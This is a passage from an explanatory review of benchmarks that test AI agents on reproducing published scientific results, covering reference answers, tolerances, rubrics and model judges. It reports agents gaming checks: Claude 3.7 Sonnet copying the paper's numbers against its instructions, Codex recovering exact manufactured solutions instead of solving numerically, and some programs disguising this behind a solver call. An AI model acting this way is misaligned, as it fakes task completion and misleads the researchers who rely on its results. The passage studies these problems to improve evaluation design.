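Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 27 points when it could see the answers, even though the instructions forbade using the paper's numbers as a fallback. The copying often began after several failed attempts at the computation. In Ye and colleagues' scores, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained more than 15 points, although they report a gain of 15 to 20% or more for "certain agents". Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini gained between 7 and 9 points. The other three lost two or three points, which is about as much as scores vary by chance.

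In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) found that agents in early versions of their system often copied the published results when they had access. In the final version, the agents never see the paper.

Memory is harder to rule out. No model guessed more than 8.3% of the answers correctly, and Ye and colleagues conclude that leakage is not a concern, though they caution that the rate is not a strict upper limit. Their conclusion is more convincing for GPT-5, whose guesses were right a tenth as often as its computed answers, than for o3 and o4-mini, whose guesses were right more than half as often. These ratios don't measure the share of passes that came from memory, because a model can also use general knowledge of astrophysics to estimate some quantities closely enough to fall within a generous tolerance. Checking whether correct guesses match the printed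 digits exactly could separate remembered values from estimates, which would only come close.

To test for memorization, Kohler and colleagues compared five papers published before the models' knowledge cutoff (August 2025) with five published after it. They found no significant difference in how well agents reproduced the two groups, but a comparison of ten papers could detect only a very large effect.

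### Choosing one claim in advance

A paper can contain hundreds of numbers, and the one chosen as the reference answer affects how hard the task is. For their benchmark of 100 machine learning papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference, Salunkhe and colleagues chose one number per paper, which they call the match target. It comes from the experiment that is cheapest to run while still supporting the paper's main claim. Authors usually emphasise their largest model or full set of tests, but a smaller experiment often supports the same claim at a fraction of the cost.

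In one of the papers, the claim is that a method called SharpZO can tune a vision-language model's prompts without computing gradients. The match target is an accuracy of 79.42% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, with a particular model and 16 training examples per class. The record for each target contains the experiment's settings, the metric, the reported value, the data it covers and the performance that a run must reach. Salunkhe and colleagues fix all of this before any agent starts, so nobody can loosen the tolerance after seeing the results. The agent receives the target without the settings, so it has to find the right ones in the paper.

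If the tolerance were, for illustration, 5% of the reported value, any accuracy between 75.4% and 83.4% would pass. This can be generous for machine learning papers, where a new method often beats an older one by only a point or two, so a result in that range would not by itself show that the agent had used the new method. Salunkhe and colleagues therefore also have a language model inspect the logs of each run.

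The papers fall into three levels according to what their authors released. "Run" papers have code, data and trained weights. "Retrain" papers lack the weights, so the agent must train the model, and "Reimplement" papers have no code. The best agent at each level reproduced 41% of the Run papers, 27% of the Retrain papers and 15% of the Reimplement papers. The evaluation covered four models, mostly open-weight ones, and left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so these rates probably understate what the strongest agents can do.

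Of the 400 runs, 73 reproduced the published result, and another 76 carried out the right experiment but got a result outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell how many of those 76 misses were the agent's fault, because nobody had repeated the experiments on the team's own computers. A different random seed, different hardware or an error in the paper could also explain a miss, so some of these runs may well have been marked as failures when the agent had made no mistake.

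Having to train a model makes the right experiment more likely to miss the target. This happened in 37 of 132 runs on Retrain papers but in only 24 of 136 on Run papers, where the agent can usually evaluate weights that have already been trained. A newly trained model starts from different random weights and ends up with a somewhat different accuracy. A paper may also report the best of several training runs. If five trained models have accuracies with a standard deviation of one point, the best will be about 1.2 points above the average, and an agent that trains one model will usually fall short of it.

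Running the released files does not always reproduce the published number either. For seven papers, Salunkhe and colleagues found that a setting in the released model's description or configuration file differed from the one in the paper.

### Comparing whole tables

Kohler and colleagues, by contrast, used almost every number in a paper's tables. They took 48 papers in economics and political science, with 222 tables and 14,214 filled cells. About a third of the cells are regression coefficients, which estimate how much one quantity changes with another.

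Their system works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the paper and writes a description of the methods without any results. It also copies each table and then blanks out all the values, so that only the row and column labels remain.
2. An agent receives this description, the blank tables and the original data, and writes a Python program to fill in each table.
3. The evaluators compare the new table with the original, cell by cell.
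4. Another agent compares the new program with the authors' code to find out why the cells differ.

Most of the original authors used Stata or R, and none worked mainly in Python, so even an agent that had memorized the published code would have had to translate it into Python.

Copying the tables can introduce new errors. Kohler and colleagues checked 24 tables by hand. They found no errors in the copies of ordinary upright tables, but copies of tables printed sideways or across several pages sometimes had a wrong digit in the second or third decimal place. An agent that computed the correct value for one of these cells would not exactly match the copied value.

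Each cell gets a grade based on how far it is from the original: A for up to 2%, B for up to 20%, C for up to 40%, D for up to 60%, and E for anything worse or a wrong sign. A missing value gets an F. Kohler and colleagues average the grades over each table, then over each paper. The agent with the most A grades earned an A on only about a quarter of its tables.

### Signs, magnitudes and standard errors

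The same results look much better when judged only on whether each coefficient has the right sign. Between 75% and 91% did, depending on the agent, and both extremes came from GPT-5.4 running in different agent software. A matching sign shows that the agent found an effect in the same direction as the original paper, and that direction is often the main claim of a social science paper. But it is weak evidence that the agent did the same calculation, because 68% of the original coefficients are positive and always guessing "positive" would be right that often.

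These percentages also leave out coefficients that an agent never produced. The best agent produced 86% of the coefficients and got the sign right for 91% of those, or roughly 78% of the total.

A stricter test is whether the new coefficient lies within 1.96 standard errors of the original, which is the usual 95% confidence interval. The standard error measures how much a coefficient would vary across different samples of people or firms. The best agent passed this test more than 80% of the time, and the worst passed it more than half the time.

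Accepting a coefficient within one standard error of the published one is a lenient standard for an agent that has the original data. With the same data and method, most regressions should give the same coefficient to every printed digit, however large the standard error is. An agent whose coefficient differs by one standard error has done something differently, perhaps by dropping some rows or coding a variable another way. Passing the test means the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the original finding, so a reader would probably draw similar conclusions.

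Percentage error and standard errors can disagree in both directions. Suppose the original coefficient is 0.50 with a standard error of 0.20, and the agent gets 0.15. The sign matches and the difference is 1.75 standard errors, so the agent passes that test, but it is off by 70% and gets an E. If the standard error is 0.01 and the agent gets 0.53, the error is only 6%, which earns a B, but the difference is three standard errors. (These figures are invented.)

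Under the strictest comparison, a coefficient must equal the published value after rounding to the digits printed in the paper. The strongest models achieved this for more than 40% of the coefficients they produced. A match is good evidence that the agent used the same data and an equivalent method, especially if a whole column matches, since several coefficients rarely agree to three digits by chance.

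A correct analysis can still produce a large error. Kohler and colleagues examined the coefficients that were furthest off and found that most had a problem with units. The published coefficient might be in dollars, for instance, while the data are in cents. The agent's coefficient is then a hundred times too large and gets an E, even though the analysis is the same.

In other cases, the paper leaves out something the agent needs. For example, one dataset codes Democrats as 200, but the paper never mentions this. Claude Code assumed 100 and got a C on that table, while GPT-5.4 assumed 200 and got a B. Both were guessing, so the difference in grades is weak evidence of their skill at statistics. Such gaps and contradictions between paper and code were the largest source of differences that the fourth step found. The exact share is uncertain, because human checkers confirmed only 33 of 49 causes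 that the language model had assigned.

An agent's results also vary between runs. Kohler and colleagues ran two of the agents three times on each of 20 papers. More than 80% of the tables kept the same grade or moved by one step, but in 25% to 32% of comparisons between two runs, the coefficients differed by more than 1.96 standard errors. A single run is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent can reproduce a particular coefficient.

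### Which papers can become references

Benchmark makers want papers with reproducible results. If a result can't be reproduced, they can't tell whether an agent that fails to match it made a mistake or the published result is wrong. They also want papers whose experiments take few resources to run. Papers that meet both conditions are not typical of published research.

Siegel and colleagues selected 90 of the 1,657 CodeOcean capsules in Python or R from the three fields they covered. Each capsule had to finish in under 45 minutes, take up less than 10 gigabytes, start with a simple command and give nearly the same result every time. Ye and colleagues limited computing time to six hours and needed an author who was willing to help. Kohler and colleagues used only papers that the Institute for Replication, which organises checks of social science papers, had classified as fully reproducible.

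Many papers would fail these conditions even when their authors share code and data. Siegel and colleagues looked at a 2022 challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce machine learning papers. Of the 28 papers with both code and data, only 18 were completely reproducible. For six of the other ten, the volunteers couldn't reproduce everything even after talking to the authors.

Selecting papers that experts have already reproduced makes the scores a more trustworthy measure of agents, because a failure is more likely to be the agent's fault. It also makes the scores too optimistic as a forecast of how agents would do on ordinary papers. The best agent gets the sign right 91% of the time on the selected papers, and its rate would probably be lower on papers that nobody has checked.

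Salunkhe and colleagues' strongest agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 41% of the papers with code, data and weights, 27% of those without weights and 12% of those without code. These groups made up 33%, 44% and 13% of the conference sample they classified. Weighting the success rates by these shares gives about 30%, so a benchmark that included only papers with code, data and weights would have overstated the agent's success by about 11 percentage points.

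The true figure for the conference is probably lower still. Salunkhe and colleagues excluded papers that need paid services or more than 96 hours on an H100, a powerful graphics processor, and within each group they favoured experiments that need less computing. The agents did much worse on experiments that need more, succeeding in only one of 48 runs on the papers with the largest computing budget.

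One criticism of earlier benchmarks is that they keep only papers with working code, so they can't show how agents perform on the rest. But when a paper has no code, nobody may have confirmed that its published result can be reproduced, and an agent that follows the paper faithfully may still fail to match it.

SocSci-Repro-Bench (2026) includes both social science results that are known to reproduce and results that are known not to. If an agent reports the printed number for a result that people have tried and failed to reproduce from the same materials, it has probably copied or remembered the number instead of computing it.

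## What happens when the reference answer can be worked out from the task?

Benchmark makers can mask a number that a paper prints, but in some scientific computing tasks, the data that define the problem give away the answer. With manufactured solutions, for example, the problem's maker derives the source term and boundary data from the answer, so anyone who sees those data may be able to work backwards to it without a numerical solver.

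### Building a problem from its answer

Engineers use manufactured solutions for code verification, or checking that a program solves its equations correctly. Patrick Roache described the method in a 2002 paper, *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, and people who use it also cite Oberkampf and Roy's 2010 book *Verification and Validation in Scientific Computing*. *Manufactured Solutions for the Method-of-Moments Implementation of the Electric-Field Integral Equation* (2020) follows these writers in separating code verification from solution verification, which estimates the error of one particular simulation. Code verification needs problems with known solutions because even a correct program only approximates the true solution, and the tester has to know how far off it is.

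Some equations have known solutions, but these are often too simple. *A comprehensive high-order solver verification methodology for free fluid flows* (2017) warns that such solutions may not exercise every term of the equation, and gives Couette flow as an example of a known solution. In Couette flow, a fluid lies between two plates and one plate slides past the other. The velocity changes only across the gap, so the term for how the fluid carries its own momentum along is zero.

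A manufactured solution can be as complicated as the tester likes. *OpenSBLI* (2016), which presents a tool that writes simulation programs automatically, describes the procedure:

1. Choose a formula for the solution.
2. Substitute it into the equation. The formula will not usually satisfy the equation, so a remainder is left over.
3. Put the remainder into the equation as a source term, which makes the formula an exact solution of the modified equation.
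4. Run the program on finer and finer grids, and check that the error shrinks at the rate that theory predicts for the numerical scheme.

*Verification of BOUT++ by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2016) adds that the formula should vary in time and in every spatial dimension, so that it exercises all parts of the code.

Take Poisson's equation, −Δu = f, on a square with sides of length 1, where Δu is the sum of the second derivatives of u in x and y. Choose u = sin(πx) sin(πy), which is zero on all four sides. Differentiating sin(πx) twice gives −π² sin(πx), and the same goes for y, so

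−Δu = π²u + π²u = 2π²u

The source term is therefore f = 2π² sin(πx) sin(πy). The finished problem is to find the function u that satisfies −Δu = f and is zero on the boundary.

A standard finite-difference program replaces the derivatives with differences between neighbouring grid points. For this problem, you can calculate its error by hand. Every value is 0.37% too large on a 16 by 16 grid and 0.09% too large on a 31 by 31 grid. Halving the spacing cuts the error to a quarter, as expected for this scheme.

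Now suppose a bug makes every value another 0.2% too large. The errors become 0.57% and 0.29%, so halving the spacing only halves the error, and the tester knows that something is wrong. But both errors are below the 1% that PDEViBench, the benchmark by Linghu and Wang, allows for manufactured solutions. A benchmark that compares the output on a single grid skips the fourth step, which catches small bugs.

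### Recovering the answer by division

In code verification, the program already exists before the tester makes up the problem, so nobody worries that it will simply return the formula. In a benchmark, the AI system sees the problem first and then writes the program. If the prompt shows f = 2π² sin(πx) sin(πy), a system that knows how −Δ acts on a product of sines can write

u = f / (2π²) = sin(πx) sin(πy)

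It can confirm the result by differentiating it and checking that it is zero on the boundary. A program with this one line matches the reference answer up to rounding on any grid.

Other equations need only small changes. The Helmholtz equation, −Δu − k²u = f, describes waves of a single frequency. For the same u, the source term is (2π² − k²)u, so only the divisor changes. If the solution is a sum of several sine products, each term has its own divisor. In a time-dependent problem, the initial state shows the solution's shape in space, and the source term shows how it changes over time.

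### How often an agent took the shortcut

Linghu and Wang measured how often this happens. PDEViBench's main set has 290 tasks in six equation families: Poisson, Helmholtz, heat, wave, Burgers (a simple nonlinear model of flow) and linear elasticity. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, attempted each task five times using GPT-5.2. The prompt included the source term, the boundary data and, for time-dependent problems, the initial state. The agent also received the guide that prescribes a finite-difference solver, but the prompt did not forbid working out the exact solution.

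A run counts as an endpoint pass if its program runs, returns an array of the right form, stays within the tolerance and takes at most 30 seconds on average. It counts as a route-valid pass if the returned values also come from a numerical solution of the stated problem. To find out which passes were route-valid, Linghu and Wang traced each passing program's output back to the computation that produced it. They used expert readers and, when a program was unclear, reran it on changed data.

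| Outcome | Runs | Share of 1,450 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the equation numerically | 1,037 | 71.5% |
| Evaluated the exact solution directly | 120 | 8.3% |
| Ran a solver but returned the exact solution | 5 | 0.3% |
| Did not pass | 288 | 19.9% |

The agent scores 80.1% if all 1,162 endpoint passes count and 71.5% if only route-valid passes count, a difference of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 6.9 to 10.4). Five programs ran a solver but returned the exact solution, and one of them called the solver on a system with a single unknown.

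The shortcut was much more common in some families than in others. It accounted for 63 of the 179 passes on the wave equation (35%) and 28 of the 196 on Burgers' equation (14%), but none of the 48 on linear elasticity. In the other three families combined, it accounted for 34 of the 739 passes (about 5%).

### How the shortcut changes conclusions

The shortcut inflated some families' scores more than others, which distorts the comparison of difficulty between Burgers' equation and the five linear families. With 30 defective linear tasks excluded, the agent passed 98% of its Burgers runs and 88% of its linear runs. When only route-valid passes count, the rates are 84% and 79%, so the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 5.

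Linghu and Wang found the same pattern in a regression on all 290 tasks that also allows for geometry, boundary conditions and other features. The coefficient for the advantage of Burgers tasks falls from 0.170 to 0.109 when only route-valid passes count. The coefficient for prescribing the discretisation in more detail rises from 0.087 to 0.141, although only ten tasks did so.

The choice of score can also change which of two prompts looks better. Linghu and Wang repeated the experiment with the same model, tasks and random seeds, but with a prompt that required the agent to discretise the equation and solve the resulting system. The prompt also forbade constructing the exact solution, even if the agent could infer it from the data.

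| Score | Original prompt | Prompt forbidding the exact solution |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint passes | 80.1% | 78.4% |
| Route-valid passes | 71.5% | 78.4% |

Under the new prompt, every passing program solved its equation numerically, so endpoint success and route-valid success are equal. Compared with the original prompt, endpoint success fell by 1.7 points and route-valid success rose by 6.9. The agent solved about 100 more runs numerically under the prohibition. A researcher who looked only at whether outputs matched would miss this gain, conclude that the prohibition made the agent slightly worse, and keep the original prompt.

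The agent could usually write a solver for these problems. Of the 125 runs that had returned the exact solution, 107 (86%) passed under the new prompt by solving the equation, compared with 95% of the runs that had solved their equations the first time. Returning the exact solution therefore probably hid some failures.

### Telling the agent to use a solver

The prohibition also worked in every later experiment. Linghu and Wang tested several agents and models with prompts that forbade the shortcut. Of 11,550 runs, 7,845 passed, and every pass was a numerical solution.

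In one of these experiments, they put the exact solution in the prompt. Codex, now running GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted 64 manufactured problems four times each, twice with the solution supplied and twice without it. Both prompts told the agent to solve the equation numerically. All 256 programs contained real solvers, such as time-stepping schemes and sparse finite-difference systems. With the solution supplied, all 128 runs passed. Without it, 126 did, and both failures came from a task with a sign error. (In eight of the 64 tasks, the problem statement already gave the solution away, so only 56 tasks really compare the two conditions.)

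Supplying the answer was therefore not enough to make this agent use it. But every prompt contained a rule against using it, so this experiment does not show what GPT-5.6 Sol would do without that rule.

When the main experiment was repeated, the prompt also warned that outputs with almost no error would fail a method check. The agent therefore had two reasons to write a solver, the instruction and the risk of being caught, and the experiment can't separate their effects. An agent trying only to pass the check could have evaluated the formula and added a small error to disguise it. Linghu and Wang found no passing program that did this.

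They also tested 32 problems that have no closed-form solution, so there was no formula for the agents to recover. These include diffusion through an uneven material and Poisson's equation on an L-shaped domain. Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 each attempted every problem twice. All 128 runs passed, and every program solved its equation numerically.

### Whether the agent or the task is at fault

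There is a strong case for blaming the task. Dividing f by 2π² correctly solves the stated problem, and a mathematician who noticed this would be right to do it. The original prompt did not forbid the shortcut, and the agent stopped using it once the prompt did. Linghu and Wang attribute the shortcut to the benchmark as much as to the agent.

The agent can also be criticized, because its guide told it to write a finite-difference solver. A program that returns a recovered formula is useless to an engineer who needs to solve Poisson's equation, because the engineer's source terms come from measurements or another simulation and were not derived from a known solution. The five programs that ran a solver and then returned the exact solution are harder to defend than the 120 that evaluated it openly, because someone who glanced at the code would assume that the solver had produced the output.

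In the 120 open cases, the fault lies mostly in the task design. The makers wanted to measure whether an agent can write a solver, but the problem could be solved without one, and the check could not distinguish a solver's answer from one obtained another way. Adding one instruction fixed this for every agent they tried.

Linghu and Wang ran the original prompt with only one agent, Codex with GPT-5.2, so how common the shortcut is in general remains unknown. They tested the other agents only under the prohibition, so those results don't show how often the agents would take the shortcut without it.

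### Reference answers computed on a fine grid

Benchmark makers can also compute the reference answer themselves and keep it. For the tasks without a closed-form solution, Linghu and Wang solved each equation by finite differences on a 121 by 121 grid and stored the values at the 16 by 16 points where they compare outputs. An agent that sees the whole problem statement still has to solve the equation to get close to these values.

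*CodePDE* (Li, Marwah and colleagues, 2025) took its reference answers from two existing datasets, PDEBench and the dataset of a paper on neural networks for partial differential equations. It used 100 problems from each of five families, including advection, Burgers' equation and compressible flow. For a time-dependent family, the language model writes a function that takes a batch of initial states and returns how each one develops. The score is the relative error averaged over the 100 problems.

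This design makes the answer hard to recover because the program receives the initial states as arrays of numbers only when it runs. While writing the program, the model has the equation but no formula for any particular solution. Recovering one formula would not help, since the same function has to handle 100 different initial states.

Formulas still have a place in such programs. In the advection problem, a profile moves at constant speed without changing shape, so the exact solution is the initial state shifted sideways. Li and colleagues used this formula as their comparison solver. For the reaction-diffusion equation, their comparison solver uses an exact formula for the reaction part and had an error of 0.0023. The models mostly approximated that part by finite differences, and the best of them had an error of 0.017. Using a formula in these problems is a sign of expertise because it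 follows from the equation and works for every initial state, whereas dividing by 2π² works only because the benchmark's maker happened to choose a particular answer.

Stored numerical solutions contain errors. The exact advection formula differed from the stored data by 0.00103. After the models revised their programs using the error as feedback, ten of the 16 had an identical error of 0.000974 and one reached 0.000824, both lower than the exact formula's error. The stored fields are probably off by about 0.1%, though interpolation between grid points may also contribute, so a lower error below that level does not mean a more accurate program.

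### A benchmark that uses both kinds of reference

The 645 problems in *PDEAgent-Bench* (2026) cover 11 equation families and require solvers written with professional finite-element libraries. The reference answers are manufactured solutions for 536 problems and numerical solutions for the other 109, computed with finer meshes and stricter settings than usual.

To set the tolerance, each problem's makers also run an ordinary solver, the baseline, and measure its error against the reference answer. A submitted program's error may be up to ten times the baseline's or 10⁻⁶, whichever is larger. The program may take up to three times as long as the baseline.

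For the 109 numerical references, the makers have to show that the reference is good enough. They discard a problem if the baseline and the reference differ by 5% or more. They also run a third calculation at a resolution between the two, and require the difference between successive runs to shrink. The median difference falls from 0.049% between the baseline and the middle run to 0.011% between the middle run and the reference, which shows that the runs are approaching the same field. This check would miss a wrong sign shared by all three runs, because they would then approach the same wrong field.

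The tolerance is ten times the baseline's error, so a problem where that error is just under the 5% limit gets a tolerance of nearly 50%. The loosest tolerance in the benchmark is 49%, so a program whose values were all 45% too small would pass. Tolerances this loose are rare, and the median is 0.23%.

The 536 manufactured problems have the same weakness as PDEViBench's. *PDEAgent-Bench* withholds the exact solution from the agent, but the agent does receive the source term and boundary data derived from it. In all four of the cases that it presents in detail, the formula given for the boundary values is the hidden solution itself. One of them is a Helmholtz problem on a disc of radius 0.4, where the agent reads that the boundary value is

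exp(−(x − 0.5)² − (y − 0.5)²)

This formula is also the exact solution everywhere inside the disc. On the edge, the distance from the centre is always 0.4, so the formula equals e^(−0.16), or about 0.852. The makers could have given the agent that number instead of the formula, but a careful reader could still recover the solution from the source term, which would contain the same exponential multiplied by a simple polynomial.

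In these four cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote real finite-element solvers. One passed, one was accurate but too slow, and two narrowly missed the tolerance, one of them with an error of 0.000992 against a limit of 0.000902. A short program that evaluated the boundary formula at every grid point would have passed all four. The prompt calls for a numerical solution, but its published description includes no rule against evaluating a formula. The evaluators check only that the program runs, produces accurate output and is fast enough.

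Some of the passes in *PDEAgent-Bench* may have come from programs that evaluated the exact solution, but how many is unknown. Models can't always have used this shortcut, because such programs would have passed nearly all the manufactured problems, and even the best model passed only 54% of the problems overall.

### When a near-zero error is innocent

In PDEViBench's main experiment, the size of the error was enough to identify the shortcut. All 125 programs that returned the exact solution had relative errors below 10⁻¹⁴, and none of the 1,037 numerical solutions did. A finite-difference solver normally has a visible error from the grid, such as the 0.37% in the sine example, while evaluating a formula introduces only rounding error.

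This test stops working when the reference answer is itself a numerical solution. Suppose the benchmark's makers had solved the sine problem with the standard scheme on a 16 by 16 grid and stored the result. Every stored value would be 0.37% too large. An agent that used the same scheme on the same grid would make the same error, so its answer would match the reference almost exactly. A check that treats tiny differences from the reference as suspicious would then reject an honest solution. This explains the 24 matches to within 10⁻¹⁰ among Linghu and Wang's 128 runs without a closed form.

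Linghu and Wang conclude that a near-zero error points to the shortcut only when the reference is an exact solution. Even then there are exceptions. A real finite-element calculation produced the smallest baseline error in *PDEAgent-Bench*, 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ measured against an exact solution.

An ordinary solver can produce such a small error when its numerical scheme reproduces the solution exactly. For example, the equation −u″ = 2 on the interval from 0 to 1, with u = 0 at both ends, has the solution u = x(1 − x). The standard difference formula for a second derivative is exact for quadratic functions, so the solver gets every grid value correct to within rounding error, even on a three-point grid. A benchmark that failed every output with an error below 10⁻¹⁴ could reject that solver, so its makers would have to avoid manufactured solutions that the usual schemes reproduce exactly.

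## How does a rubric stand in for a single reference answer?

A single number, array or field works as a reference answer when a task has one output and correct programs roughly agree on it. When an agent has to reproduce a whole research paper, it produces code, logs, tables and plots, and two good reproductions may have almost no numbers in common.

Suppose a paper claims that a forecasting method gets worse when one of its components is removed, and reports that the score falls from 0.60 to 0.54. Two agents train their own models and repeat the experiment correctly. One gets a fall from 0.65 to 0.58, and the other gets a fall from 0.56 to 0.50. A comparison with the paper's numbers would need a tolerance of 0.05 to accept both agents. But that tolerance would also accept an agent that got 0.57 with and without the component, which contradicts the claim. A rubric criterion that requires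 the score to fall accepts the first two agents and rejects the third.

A rubric contains many criteria of this kind. It can also give partial credit to an agent that built most of a project but failed at the end, whereas a comparison with one final value would give that agent no credit.

### PaperBench's tree of requirements

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to replicate 20 papers from ICML 2024, a machine learning conference. The agent receives the paper and some clarifications from its authors, but may not look at their code. It has to write a repository with a script that runs all the experiments. The evaluators then copy the repository to a fresh machine and run the script there, to distinguish its output from numbers the agent had already saved.

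Each paper has its own rubric, written with help from one of the paper's authors and never shown to the agent. The rubric is a tree whose top requirement is that the agent reproduce the paper's core contributions. This divides into a requirement for each contribution, and those divide into more specific ones, such as fine-tuning a particular model with the settings that the paper gives. The rubric's writers kept dividing requirements until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. The undivided requirements are called leaves, and the 20 rubrics have 8,316 of them in total.

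There are three types of leaf:

- a code development leaf asks whether the source code appears to implement something correctly;
- an execution leaf asks whether a particular step really ran when the evaluators ran the script;
- a result match leaf asks whether the output supports a particular result in the paper.

The judge gives each leaf a 1 or a 0. The score of every requirement above the leaves is the weighted average of the scores directly below it, and the score at the top is the agent's score for the paper. The weights reflect how important a requirement is, not how hard it is to meet.

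For example, suppose a paper has two contributions with weights 3 and 1. Each has a code leaf and an execution leaf, both with weight 1, and a result leaf with weight 2. An agent meets every requirement for the second contribution. For the first, its code looks right and runs but gives the wrong result. The first contribution scores (1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5 and the second scores 1. The agent's total is (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1)/4 = 0.625, even though it didn't reproduce the paper's main result.

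Starace and colleagues considered using result leaves alone, since an agent that matches all the results has replicated the paper by definition. They added the other leaf types to give credit for partial progress. They also decided against using code leaves alone, because a judge cannot reliably tell whether code is correct without running it.

PaperBench also offers a cheaper version of the benchmark that grades only code leaves, and OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on it, compared with 24.4% on the full benchmark. The two versions require different amounts of work, but the gap suggests that code that looks right to a judge often fails to run or gives the wrong results. The types of leaf also make up for one another's weaknesses. For a result leaf, the judge sees the script and its output but not the rest of the source code, so a program that prints invented numbers might pass, but it should fail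 the code leaves.

In the main experiment, the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. Humans also scored well below 100%. On three of the papers, people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning reached 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts per paper, while o1 scored 26.6% on the same papers. The original authors' code would probably not score 100% either, because it is often incomplete or contains bugs.

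### Testing the judge against human graders

Human experts needed tens of hours to grade the attempts at a single paper, so Starace and colleagues used a language model, o3-mini, as the judge. It grades one leaf of the rubric at a time, with the paper, the rubric and the ten most relevant files from the repository in its prompt. Grading one submission costs about $66.

To test this judge, they graded every leaf by hand in partial replications of five papers and compared the judge's verdicts with their own. They summarised the agreement with the F1 score, which combines the share of leaves passed by the judge that also passed by hand with the share of leaves passed by hand that the judge also passed. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and random verdicts scored 0.49.

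| Judge | F1 score | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

The chosen judge also had an accuracy of 0.83, so it got about one leaf in six wrong. Wrong passes and wrong fails only partly cancel in a weighted average when most leaves fail. Suppose the leaves have equal weights and the judge misgrades 17% of the leaves that should pass and 17% of those that should fail. A submission that deserves 0.20 would then score 0.2 × 0.83 + 0.8 × 0.17 = 0.30.

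The judge can't have overscored every submission by that much, because some agents averaged less than 5% in total. Its errors must depend on the kind of submission, but five papers are too few to show how. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is less accurate than an expert, and they call for tests with submissions designed to fool it.

### PRBench's stored numbers and four scores

The rubrics in PRBench rely more on stored numbers. More than 20 research groups at Peking University contributed the benchmark's 30 tasks, which come from 11 subfields of physics. Each group chose a paper with enough results to check, typically five to ten figures or tables, and a method that the paper itself explains in detail. An expert then implemented the method and reproduced the main figures and tables.

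Qiu and colleagues store the output of these reference solutions in CSV files, as numbers with six to eight significant digits. They compare numbers rather than plots because models often misread the axes of plots.

The second expert checks that the numbers match the paper and make physical sense, and that the reference solution follows the method the paper describes. The two experts can therefore catch a reference solution that produces the right curve by the wrong method. The rubric and its tolerances are also refined at this stage.

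The agent sees only the instructions and the paper. After it has finished, the evaluators copy the reference data and the reference solution into its working environment, where a second agent acts as the judge. The judge gives four scores, which the evaluators combine as follows:

S = 0.05 · S(method) + 0.30 · S(code) + 0.60 · S(data) + 0.05 · S(completeness)

The method score measures whether the agent identified the right formulas and algorithms, and the code score whether its program implements them. The data score measures how well the output agrees with the CSV files, and the completeness score whether the agent delivered all the required files. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34%:

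| Dimension | Weight | Score | Points contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | 0.05 | 78% | 3.9 |
| Code | 0.30 | 43% | 12.9 |
| Data | 0.60 | 21% | 12.6 |
| Completeness | 0.05 | 92% | 4.6 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 34.0 |

Method and completeness have only a tenth of the weight but make up a quarter of the agent's total score. The agent usually understood the paper and delivered the files, but most of the numbers in them were wrong.

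### What the weights reward

Suppose an agent's method and completeness scores are perfect. With perfect data and worthless code, it would score 0.05 + 0 + 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.70. This could happen if it remembered the published numbers or found a simpler calculation that lands close to them. With perfect code but no correct data, it would score 0.05 + 0.30 + 0 + 0.05 = 0.40. This could happen if, for example, it ran its program with the wrong parameters.

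These weights make sense if the numbers matter most, and they still allow some credit for good code ruined by a small slip. In one task, an agent's program for a magnetic susceptibility had the right structure but left out a factor of i, the imaginary unit, in one term. Every value in the output array became NaN ("not a number"), so a comparison of the numbers alone would score the program the same as no program at all.

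The choice of weights can change a ranking. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 18.5% overall, Minimax 2.7 scored 18.0% and GLM-5 scored 17.9%. On data alone, the order reverses, and GLM-5 scored 10.6%, Minimax 10.0% and DeepSeek 8.9%. The differences are small and may be due to chance, since each agent attempted each task only three times. But these results give a reader who cares only about correct numbers no reason to prefer DeepSeek.

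A weighted average can also hide failure in one dimension behind strength in others. A run with a code score of 0.70 and perfect scores for everything else would total 0.91, even though almost a third of what the rubric requires of the code is missing or wrong. Qiu and colleagues therefore also count how often a run scores above 0.9 in all four dimensions. A run needs both the right program and the right numbers to meet this standard, and no agent met it on any task.

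Qiu and colleagues do not report testing their judge against human graders. The data scores are probably more reliable than the code scores, since the judge has stored numbers and tolerances for the data. But the judge also checks whether the output follows the expected physical trend, which leaves some room for interpretation.

### When the agent already knows the result

*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoMat, a benchmark in which an agent is given a claim from a paper and must produce evidence for or against it. One claim is that two kinds of defect in a crystal have formation energies of 6.1 and 1.3 electronvolts. The agent can read both numbers in the task, so returning them is not evidence for the claim, and the judge has to look at how the agent got its result.

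AutoMat has 85 claims from ten papers. Huang and colleagues started with 96 and dropped 11 after a review. For each claim, materials scientists wrote a step-by-step procedure for reproducing it, based on information from the paper's authors. The agent never sees this procedure, but it receives the paper and, for some claims, code, data or finished simulation output. A claim may concern a single number, an ordering, a range, a figure or a structure. For example, one claim lists the shapes that neighbouring atoms form around an ion at five points on its path through a crystal.

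The judge is a language model that can open the run's files, search the logs and compare what the agent did with the hidden procedure. It scores fidelity to the method, execution, accuracy, completeness and scientific rigour from 1 to 5, and gives an overall score on the same scale. A 5 requires the exact method and a result within the reported tolerance, while a 4 allows minor deficiencies and a result within about twice the tolerance. A 3 means the result is only roughly right or some parameters differ. Huang and colleagues count a run as successful if its overall score is 4 or 5.

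No formula connects the five dimensions to the overall score. One run received a 4 overall although it had tested its model on the wrong part of the data and scored only 2 for rigour. The run would have failed under a rule like PRBench's, which requires a high score in every dimension.

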